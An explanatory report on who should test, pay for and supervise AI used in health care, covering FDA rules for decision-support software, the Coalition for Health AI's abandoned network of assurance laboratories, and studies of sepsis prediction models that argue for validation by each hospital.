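# Third-Party Assurance of AI in Health Care and Other Safety-Critical Fields: Who Should Test, Who Should Pay and Who Should Supervise

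## What third-party assurance of AI means and who can provide it

In third-party assurance of artificial intelligence, a body that neither made nor uses an AI system judges that system, or the organisation behind it, so that others can rely on the judgement. Older industries have long used third parties in this way. Private laboratories test electrical goods and private accreditors inspect hospitals, usually with some oversight from a government agency.

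Interest in doing the same for AI has grown quickly in the United States, partly because no government has the staff to test every system itself. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. According to the survey, outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's own staff and could bring expertise the developer lacks, but nobody has a dependable way to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure.

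### Who checks, and what the check is

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards bodies. It sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the maker or owner of the thing being checked, even if the maker hires a consultant, as long as the maker controls the work. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a buyer. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

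Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a hospital that tests an AI tool before using it is a second party, however rigorous its test. More surprisingly, ISO/IEC also classes regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI policy define third parties more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology counts any outside party that assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies a system as a third party, which would include a government laboratory.

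Testing measures a property of a thing by a set procedure. Validation, in clinical AI, means testing whether a system performs well enough for a stated use in a stated population, such as warning of sepsis in adults on general wards. An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements set beforehand, and it often concerns records and procedures more than performance. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets its requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, though in American health care the word also means a private body's approval of a hospital.

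ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An auditing firm that no client owns or directs is independent, but it may not be impartial if it hopes a client will hire it again. A certificate does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

### Products and organisations

"Certified AI" can mean that somebody tested the tool, or that somebody inspected the hospital or developer that manages it. People often confuse the two, but a well-run hospital can still buy a bad tool, and a hospital with a good tool may have nobody answering its alerts.

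The case for inspecting organisations rather than individual tools rests largely on the number of tools. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022) argued in *Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support* that regulators could not keep up if they assessed every decision-support tool. They proposed that a regulator approve "AI-ready" partnerships of hospitals and vendors, which could then deploy tools on their own. To qualify, a partnership would need sound digital infrastructure, a working relationship with its suppliers, quality systems covering each tool from data to updates, trained staff, and enough openness for outsiders to review its results. They acknowledged that hospitals with little money or technical staff could be shut out.

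A milder version already exists in joint guidance on how hospitals should manage AI, issued by the Joint Commission, a private accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit membership body. According to the summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance recommends that hospitals request bias data from vendors, test tools on local data, repeat bias audits and train staff for their roles. A hospital that did all of this could still have a tool that misses half its cases, but it would be more likely to discover the problem.

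### Six jobs

Any assurance scheme, for a product or an organisation, has six jobs in it.

1. Setting the standard, which means deciding what counts as good enough. A legislature, an agency or a non-profit coalition can do this. A hospital committee does it too when it chooses how sensitive an alarm should be.
2. Testing the product or inspecting the organisation. Government scientists, non-profit laboratories, hospitals and commercial firms are all candidates.
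3. Paying for the work. The money can come from the developer, the buyer, a levy on the industry or the taxpayer.
4. Accrediting the tester. A public agency can do this directly or leave it to a private accreditation body.
5. Acting on the result. Somebody needs the power to block a sale, withdraw a certificate or switch the tool off.
6. Answering for mistakes, to patients, courts or regulators.

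Arguments about "government or private" testing often concern one or two of these jobs. A person can want private testing and public standards, or public funding for private laboratories. One body can also hold several jobs at once. ISO/IEC note that the owner of a scheme, who develops and maintains its rules, may be a public authority, a trade association or an assessor. An assessor that owns a scheme sets the rules it assesses against.

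Political scientists have a general theory of regulation through third parties. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual two-party model of a regulator and its target. In health AI, the regulator might be a federal agency, the intermediary a testing laboratory and the target a software company. Regulators turn to intermediaries for operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy, and a given intermediary may be strong in one and weak in another.

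The model is useful here mainly because it widens the idea of capture. In the classic case, a company comes to dominate its regulator. When there is an intermediary, the company can dominate the intermediary instead, which is easier if the company pays for the assessment and can switch to a more lenient assessor. The intermediary can also influence the regulator. Inspection firms press for rules that documents can satisfy, because reviewing documents is cheaper than visiting sites. A regulator can also dominate its intermediary, or set one up mainly to appear active. An accreditor can be added to supervise the intermediary, but then someone has to supervise the accreditor. In a follow-up paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stressed that it matters how intermediaries are chosen and who chooses them.

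Hospitals don't fit neatly into one role in the model, though it allows for overlaps. A hospital is an intermediary when it tests a company's tool and a target when an accreditor inspects how it manages its tools. The model doesn't estimate how often each kind of capture happens. That has to be judged from the record of industries that have delegated inspection for decades.

### What the FDA reviews

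Health care raises the question of who should check sharply because the public regulator covers only part of the field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's non-binding reading of the law, explains the four conditions that software must meet to escape, all of them together:

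- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It works on medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

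The FDA therefore still oversees software that analyzes scans, but much of the software that analyzes health records falls outside its oversight. A small change in what a tool predicts can determine whether the agency oversees it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device to oversee. It makes this distinction because people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias, and do so more when they have no time to check.

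Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, shows how far practice can depart from that line. At least 350,000 US adults who develop it each year die during their hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, and early treatment matters a great deal. The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Yet Zhang and colleagues described the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, as running in hundreds of hospitals with no visible regulatory scrutiny. Another sepsis product, AWARE, had gone through the FDA as a moderate-to-high-risk device. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) still described sepsis software as in broad, routine use in the US while no commercial product had clearance as a device.

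That has begun to change. Prenosis received FDA authorisation for a sepsis tool on 2 April 2024, MedTech Dive reported. A second company, Bayesian Health, applied in March 2025 and received clearance on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The agency reviewed that application without an outside reviewer. This type of clearance means the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

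The boundary also affects what companies build. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, complains in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts, to avoid device status. Someone who wants stricter rules could cite the same behaviour, because it leaves hospitals with tools that nobody outside has checked.

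Regulation remains unsettled for software that teaching hospitals build for themselves and for generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for the hospitals' software because he thinks it should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance is on the agency's list for the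 coming year.

### Why a tool can work in one hospital and fail in another

Even with complete FDA coverage, a model could perform poorly at hospitals other than those where it was developed. Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three hospital systems, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*. Zhang and colleagues recount that when researchers tested it on patients at the University of Michigan, it missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every true one.

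One cause is that record-based tools depend on how staff document and code what they see, which differs between hospitals. Another is the timing of the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the model's performance on 77,000 hospitalised adults. In that study, the model looked accurate when researchers scored predictions made after patients had already received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it. A tool whose predictions reflect doctors' suspicions will look most accurate where doctors already recognise sepsis quickly, which is also where it will help least.

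An alarm is also less likely to be right in a hospital where fewer patients have the condition. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, a copy of the FDA's summary, gives the results of a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of the encounters with sepsis and did not flag 89.5% of those without. If those rates were the same everywhere, a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis would get about 56 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 36% of alarms would be right. A hospital where 2% develop it would get about 16 true alarms and 103 false ones, so 13% would be right. Nurses in the second hospital might reasonably start to ignore the device.

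### One tool under two arrangements

Lantern is an invented product that reads health records and alerts nurses to likely sepsis. A large teaching hospital and a small rural one both want it. The six jobs could be assigned in many ways, including these two.

| Job | Laboratory arrangement | Hospital arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The FDA | Each hospital's AI committee, using non-profit guidance |
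| Testing | A non-profit laboratory, on records from six teaching hospitals | Each hospital, on its own patients |
| Paying | The developer | The hospital |
| Accrediting the tester | A public body | Nobody accredits the test; a private accreditor inspects the hospital's procedures |
| Acting on the result | The FDA allows or blocks the sale | The hospital switches Lantern on or leaves it off |
| Answering for mistakes | The developer | The hospital and its clinicians |

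Now suppose Lantern has a flaw. It needs up-to-date vital signs, but nurses at the rural hospital enter them at the end of the shift, so the alerts come hours late.

Under the laboratory arrangement, Lantern passes because the six teaching hospitals record vital signs promptly. The rural hospital buys it, relying on the certificate, and has no particular reason to look further. If patients are harmed, the developer is accountable, but it can point to having passed the test. But if the flaw had shown up in the laboratory's records, a single refusal to certify Lantern would have protected every hospital in the country.

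Under the hospital arrangement, only a test at the rural hospital could reveal the problem, and that hospital may be the least able to run one. OR Manager (2025), summarising an article by legal scholars, made this point about smaller community hospitals in general. If the rural hospital does run the test, it finds the flaw and leaves Lantern off, but nothing obliges it to tell the next rural hospital. It also has a user's interest in the outcome and may already have signed the contract.

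Organisations are already disputing the last row of the table. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That argument is hard to reconcile with the hospital arrangement, in which the hospital evaluates the tools.

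Four positions dominate the debate over how to divide responsibility for assurance. The first would have a shared network of assurance laboratories test products on patient data that the developers had not seen. The second would leave validation to the hospitals that use the tools. The third, which extends well beyond health care, would have government license private firms, known as independent verification organisations, to check AI systems or their developers. The fourth would have a public body do the evaluating instead of private gatekeepers. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether the party that pays for an evaluation influences its findings, whether a public body can supervise work that it does not do itself, and whether anyone can yet test AI well enough to certify it.

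## The case for a shared network of health AI testing laboratories

The idea of a shared network comes mainly from *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024), which the medical journal JAMA published online in December 2023. The paper proposed that government and industry jointly set up laboratories to test health AI models by agreed methods and share the reports widely. CHAI, whose board included the paper's lead authors, then spent about a year trying to build the network. It never came into being, largely because nobody settled who would pay for it.

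### Why share the testing

Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations for reporting how a model performs or where its data came from, according to *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an Applied Clinical Trials news report on the paper. But published trials each used their own criteria, so a hospital could not easily compare two sepsis alarms, and no national body offered an objective evaluation of either. Shah and colleagues also wanted software that regulators do not review, such as tools for early disease detection, billing and scheduling, to be tested as rigorously as software that they do.

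Much of the work of testing a tool is the same everywhere. If 100 hospitals want Lantern, the invented sepsis alarm from the previous section, each has to pull old records, decide which patients really had sepsis, run the software and find someone who can interpret the results. One participant at an October 2024 CHAI meeting guessed that health systems together spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single technology, yet each got only the evaluation it could afford alone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*.

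Some hospitals can't afford to test their AI tools at all. A survey cited by the American Heart Association (2025) found that only 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had validated it on local data before switching it on, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. A rural hospital with no data scientists could not have done this work, though some of the hospitals that skipped it may not have bothered.

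A hospital testing an AI tool on its own records may have too few patients from a given group to learn much about how well the tool works for them. Suppose it treats 40 septic patients from one ethnic minority in a year. If Lantern detects sepsis in 80% of them, the hospital can trust that figure only to within about 12 percentage points either way. Twenty-five such hospitals pooling their records would have 1,000 patients and could trust the figure to within about 2.5 points, which no single hospital could achieve by spending more on statisticians.

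### What a laboratory would test

Shah and colleagues described several levels of evaluation, which for Lantern might look like this:

- Technical performance and bias. The laboratory runs Lantern on old records and counts the cases it catches, the cases it misses and the false alarms.
- Subgroups. The laboratory repeats the count separately for, say, older patients, Black patients and patients on dialysis.
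- Usability. Researchers follow nurses who work with Lantern, to see whether they notice the alerts and act on them.
- Simulated consequences. Before launch, the laboratory estimates what would happen to patients, given a hospital's policies and the number of staff free to respond.

They also wanted the laboratories to keep monitoring models after hospitals had put them into use.

The simulation matters because an accurate alarm can still do little good. In the earlier example, a hospital gets 56 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. Suppose the nurses have time to answer only half of the alarms and cannot tell which are correct. They would reach about 28 of the 70 patients with sepsis (40%), although the software flagged 56. A hospital with twice the staff could answer every alarm and get twice the benefit from the same software.

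This is a problem for the proposed network, because hospitals can share less of an evaluation the closer it gets to measuring whether patients benefit. A laboratory can count hits and misses on its own, but it needs information about each hospital's staffing and policies to run the simulation, and actual nurses for the usability study.

In their JAMA paper, Shah and colleagues considered several alternatives, including local laboratories, national laboratories under government control, commercial laboratories, and help for developers to test their products locally. Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, objected that if each provider had to build its own laboratory, smaller hospital systems would fall behind the big academic centres. They thought commercial laboratories under large AI developers would be ethically suspect. They also conceded that a national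 network would approve disappointing tools if it ignored how individual providers work. Shah and colleagues preferred a mixture of public and private laboratories to one national organisation, because models were numerous and varied and some testing had to be local. They recommended starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

The paper suggests that laboratories could work with developers to fix particular faults, such as bias. This is hard to reconcile with independence, because a laboratory that has helped to fix a model has an interest in finding that the fix worked.

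### CHAI's plan

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the fullest account of what followed. CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, with Anderson as chief executive. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. Some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, so CHAI stood to gain when those companies did well.

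The plan had grown by March 2024, when Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. They would test models by a common method, and CHAI would publish the results as public report cards. Anderson compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify electrical goods, and to Consumer Reports, a product-rating magazine that its readers pay for. Because the two are funded differently, the comparisons left open who would pay CHAI's laboratories.

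In October, CHAI (2024) announced draft rules for certifying testing laboratories. It wrote them with the ANSI National Accreditation Board and based them on ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for such laboratories. To be certified, a laboratory would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers, protect developers' intellectual property and show that its patient data met quality requirements drawn from FDA guidance. It would then test models with CHAI's metrics and help to fill in a "model card" listing the developer, the intended use and patients, the type of model and data, the main performance figures, and known risks and biases. A federal rule already required similar disclosures for AI that developers supplied through certified health-record systems, and CHAI wanted its card to cover the rest of health AI.

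By then 32 sites were candidates for certification, and Anderson promised the first two laboratories by the end of the year. He expected members to press for tighter standards to stop developers from picking whichever laboratory would give them the best result, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*.

The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025), which set out the final rules, dealt with some of this. Providers that issued validation reports had to use CHAI's tests for the use in question. CHAI would audit providers and review model cards before publishing them. A provider that broke the conflict-of-interest rules would get a written warning for the first violation, be removed from CHAI's list for three months for the second, and be removed for at least a year for the third.

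But the handbook left developers with a great deal of control. A developer would specify the test data, draw up the statistical plan and decide whether the model card went into the public registry. CHAI would not receive confidential results without the developer's written agreement. Only months earlier, CHAI had promised in *Building Trust in Health AI* that results would be public. Under the handbook, a developer that disliked its test results could keep them private. The next hospital would then have to find the fault for itself, which was the duplication the network was meant to prevent.

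### Testing a model without seeing it

Hospitals can't hand patient records to every software company that asks, and companies don't want to hand their models to hospitals that may build rival products. The first provider that CHAI certified, a company named BeeKeeperAI, had a technical answer. In May 2025 it announced that its EscrowAI platform would let developers test heart-failure models on records from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. A test goes roughly as follows, according to CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* and the BeeKeeperAI announcement:

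1. The developer and the hospital agree in writing on what the model is, what data the test needs, what outputs it should produce and what conflicts of interest exist.
2. The hospital assembles matching records in its own secure computing environment and attests that they meet the specification.
3. The developer sends the model into a "trusted execution environment" there. This is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read.
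4. The model runs on the records inside the sealed area. The developer never sees the records, the hospital never sees the inside of the model, and BeeKeeperAI takes possession of neither.
5. The platform produces a performance report and keeps a permanent log of which version of the model ran on which version of the data.

This deals well with secrecy but does much less about the choice of patients. The developer writes the specification and the hospital vouches for its own records, so an auditor could confirm from the log that a test took place as described, but not that its patients resembled those of a clinic in Kansas. Mount Sinai is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI, which both organisations disclose on their pages. CHAI's rules did not forbid such ties, but required disclosure and some separation of interests.

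The arrangement also lacked users. When it opened, no models were being tested and none were in the pipeline, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said that many start-ups had less to test than they let on, and that for those already selling, another validation "could create waves". A company with paying customers can lose a lot from an independent test, and nothing required it to take one. The service also could not test how well a model worked on a prospective buyer's own patients, which is what many buyers would most like to know.

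### The missing customer

At the October 2024 meeting in Las Vegas, about 80 CHAI members tried to work out who the laboratories' customer was. They found one fairly easy case. A developer might want a laboratory's results before FDA review, and participants agreed that the developer should pay.

Many algorithms never go to the FDA, however, including some that large academic centres build for themselves. It was unclear why Duke or Mayo would send a laboratory a model it had developed on its own data for its own patients. A hospital buying a product had a better reason to want a test, but participants disagreed about who should pay for it. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, since hospitals already bear the cost of trying products out. Others pointed out that a vendor that paid for the test would add the cost to its price anyway, and might expect a stamp of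 approval in return. The doctor suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share rising over time.

The proposed network also faced practical objections. One attendee compared the variety of health AI to the differences between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A laboratory specialized enough to judge one kind of imaging software properly might not find enough work to stay in business. Hospitals and companies also worried about exposing intellectual property to a laboratory inside a competing institution.

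If the registry is public, each hospital does best by waiting for another to pay for testing, but if the results stay private, hospitals keep repeating each other's tests. Developers will pay when they expect good results, or when customers or regulators insist. The argument that one good test can serve everybody therefore supports paying for tests with public money or an industry levy, and CHAI had no power to raise either.

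### From laboratories to partners

No laboratory had been certified by Anderson's end-of-year deadline. He later told Fierce Healthcare that the concept had collapsed in early 2025, after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. CHAI decided to concentrate on governance, meaning how a hospital keeps track of its AI tools once they are running.

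CHAI was slow to announce this. On 3 June 2025 Anderson told members that the laboratories were "not dead" and described the move to a new term, "assurance resource provider", as a matter of naming. BeeKeeperAI was one such provider, but four more companies that CHAI named in June did something quite different. Signal1, for example, sells software that hospitals can use to manage their own AI tools. The software helps a hospital check those tools, but it does not provide third-party testing.

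This explains why some reports said CHAI was certifying laboratories after others had said the plan was abandoned. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, which drew on Politico's reporting, put the number of certified laboratories at two. One must be BeeKeeperAI. The other was probably Gesund.ai, which announced its certification on 2 October 2025 in *Gesund.ai Joins Forces with the Coalition for Health AI* (2025). CHAI had certified companies that could help test models, under rules derived from the laboratory plan, but it had scrapped the national network, with its 30 sites and public report cards.

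CHAI's certificates did not last either. In January 2026 CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* listed 11 companies under the headings "certified" and "upcoming". In February, according to Signal1, CHAI asked companies in the programme to stop describing themselves as certified and replaced the programme with a broader Partner Program. In a CHAI release (2026), the head of Ferrum Health, one of the partners, described the Partner Program as a way for companies to align with CHAI's frameworks and document what they can do.

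### Why the plan failed

CHAI says it listened to its members. Anderson wrote to Fierce Healthcare that some founders had started with a hypothesis about laboratories, but that as more clinicians and health systems joined, CHAI learned that they wanted a wider set of tools. He said in an interview that CHAI had assumed doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but they turned out to care more about monitoring afterwards.

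CHAI's explanation has some merit. Signal1's chief operating officer, Mara Lederman, described hospitals growing anxious as they went from 50 AI tools to 100 or 300 with little idea how well they were working. But the hospital that Anderson cited was among the richest in the country, and the laboratories were meant mainly for hospitals that could not do the work themselves. The JAMA proposal also included monitoring from the start, so demand for it was hardly a reason to abandon the network. The more important difference is commercial, because a hospital benefits directly from monitoring software it buys, while a public test it pays for mostly benefits others. CHAI's explanation is therefore largely another way of saying that the network lacked a paying customer.

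The timing weakens the political explanation for CHAI's change of course. Trump administration officials publicly attacked CHAI as a would-be regulator in October 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon left afterwards, but CHAI had changed course months earlier. By Anderson's account, its relations with the new administration had been good until the attacks.

The change of government may still have had a less visible effect. Days before the Biden administration ended, the health department published a plan that raised the possibility of federal rules to support public-private validation of AI. Such rules could have brought in the missing customers. Shawn Griffin, who runs the health accreditor URAC, told Fierce Healthcare that organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation that regulators don't require, and that regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it.

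CHAI also made things harder for itself. An executive who had worked closely with it told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that it rushed to define products before its members had agreed on a purpose. The October meeting supports this account, since members were still asking who the customer was about ten weeks before the first laboratories were due.

### What survives of the idea

CHAI still publishes governance guides and methods for testing particular kinds of AI. A registry of model cards has been in a trial version since late 2025, according to CHAI's *Building Trust Together*. But the evidence that the laboratories were supposed to produce is still scarce. In December 2026 Anderson was discussing state "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out AI, as a possible source of that evidence. He thought the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than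 policy, according to *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026).

Other organisations have partly filled the gap. URAC began accrediting developers and users of AI in September 2025, and about ten organisations had signed up by the end of that year. It examines how they run their AI programmes, not the tools themselves. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, issued a standard for predictive health AI. Developers declare their own compliance with it, and the association does not know how many have used it.

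*Misaligned by design*, a Nordic proposal on generative AI in primary care, keeps more of the original design but changes who runs it. It recommends regional centres hosted by existing medicines agencies and notified bodies, the assessors that EU governments designate to check medical devices. Networks of primary-care researchers would supply cases and clinics for testing. The centres would audit data sets, try to provoke the AI into making things up, and monitor it in use. Because the hosts already have public mandates, no new agency would be needed.

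The closest surviving American equivalent to CHAI's network is a laboratory that the American Heart Association launched in October 2025 with Dandelion Health, a company that holds de-identified patient records. It is much narrower and takes only predictive AI for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*, Dandelion tests the model, an expert panel reviews the findings, and the laboratory estimates the tool's effect on a hospital's finances. Developers pay for the evaluation. The association has since renamed the laboratory AI TORCH.

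In July 2026, Ultromics issued a press release with one of the American Heart Association laboratory's results, an assessment of the company's EchoGo Heart Failure software. The software looks for a type of heart failure that doctors often miss because the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. According to Ultromics' *American Heart Association AI Assessment Lab Report*, it could have identified the condition an average of 263 days earlier in patients whose diagnosis otherwise came late. The laboratory's model projected 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years, and up to $1.9 million in extra revenue for a health system.

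Those numbers come from a model built on old records. Nobody followed patients whose doctors had used the software, so the estimate of lives saved assumes that doctors would have acted on the earlier warning and that treatment would have worked. The release gives no false-alarm rate. It discloses that the association's venture fund had invested in Ultromics, but states that the laboratory operates independently of the fund. A developer with a disappointing report would have had little reason to publicise it.

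For hospitals that cannot run their own tests, Dandelion can pick out records that resemble a given hospital's patients and test the model on those. This is much better for a small hospital than relying on results from Boston or New York. But matching the patients does not reproduce the hospital's working practices. A data set matched to Lantern's rural buyer, for example, could have the right ages and diagnoses and still miss the nurses' late entry of vital signs.

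## The case for validation by the hospitals that use the tools

Anyone who tried Lantern at the rural hospital would probably notice the late vital signs within days. Many researchers who study clinical prediction therefore want each hospital to do local validation, which means testing a tool on its own patients before switching it on and for as long as it runs. The scientific argument for this is very strong, but many hospitals don't do it. A small hospital would struggle even with plenty of money, because it treats too few patients to measure much.

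### Why one good test is not enough

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a model that passes a test in one place may fail in another, or later in the same place.

Patients differ between hospitals. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model built at the specialist centres could easily overestimate the risk elsewhere.

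Hospitals also differ in how they take measurements. Researchers usually measure how well a model tells patients apart by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients only with people of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model seems to have learned much more about which scanners hospitals use for people with broken hips than about what a broken hip looks like.

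Finally, patients and medical practice change over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average estimate was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the estimate had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the widening gap. A model's success can also make it look less accurate. If an alarm gets patients treated in time, some of them never develop the condition, and the alarm looks false.

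Van Calster and colleagues accepted that good results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, but they still advised a local study before any hospital starts using a model.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, went further. Many models take in data about how a hospital works as well as about patients' bodies, and such data don't mean the same thing everywhere. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they argued, one would have to ask how that was possible. They proposed roughly this procedure:

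1. The hospital runs the model on its own old records.
2. It then runs the model in "silent mode". The software scores current patients, the staff don't see the scores, and analysts later compare them with what happened.
3. The developer or the hospital adjusts the model, using the data from the silent period.
4. The hospital switches the model on and repeats the test at intervals.

The silent period can reveal delays that a test on old records would miss. Old records often show when a nurse took a reading, not when the nurse typed it in. Lantern would pass a test on those records because the vital signs would be treated as if they had arrived on time. In silent mode, an analyst could see that the scores arrived hours late. But a silent test can't show what nurses will do once they see the alerts.

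Nigam Shah, one of the authors, was also the lead author of the proposal for a national network of laboratories, which came out about two months later. The two ideas are compatible, because the laboratory proposal also left some testing to hospitals, and a hospital could reasonably use a laboratory's report to decide which tools are worth trying. They differ on how much work remains after that.

### What Michigan found, and what Epic changed

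The University of Michigan's evaluation of the Epic sepsis model, which found that the model missed 67% of septic patients, is the standard example of what a hospital can learn by doing its own testing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis in 7% of stays, using clinical criteria and diagnosis codes, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

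Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. This helps explain why the model's scores followed doctors' suspicions. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

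The alerts created a lot of work for little benefit. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%), most of them wrongly. Most of the septic patients it flagged were already getting antibiotics on time. The alert might have helped the other 183, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce the false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. In the later University of Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis.

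Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version uses a published clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each site's own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had first tuned it to their own records. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

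The product got much better, but it still performed quite differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis at Michigan, but only 4% at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poor patients. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. That share depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, which a testing laboratory elsewhere could not know.

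This is better evidence for local validation than the original failure, which could be blamed on a bad model. The second version is a decent model, and its users still need to test it to know where to set the alarm. Local tuning also makes central certification harder, because no hospital runs "version 2" in exactly the form a laboratory would certify.

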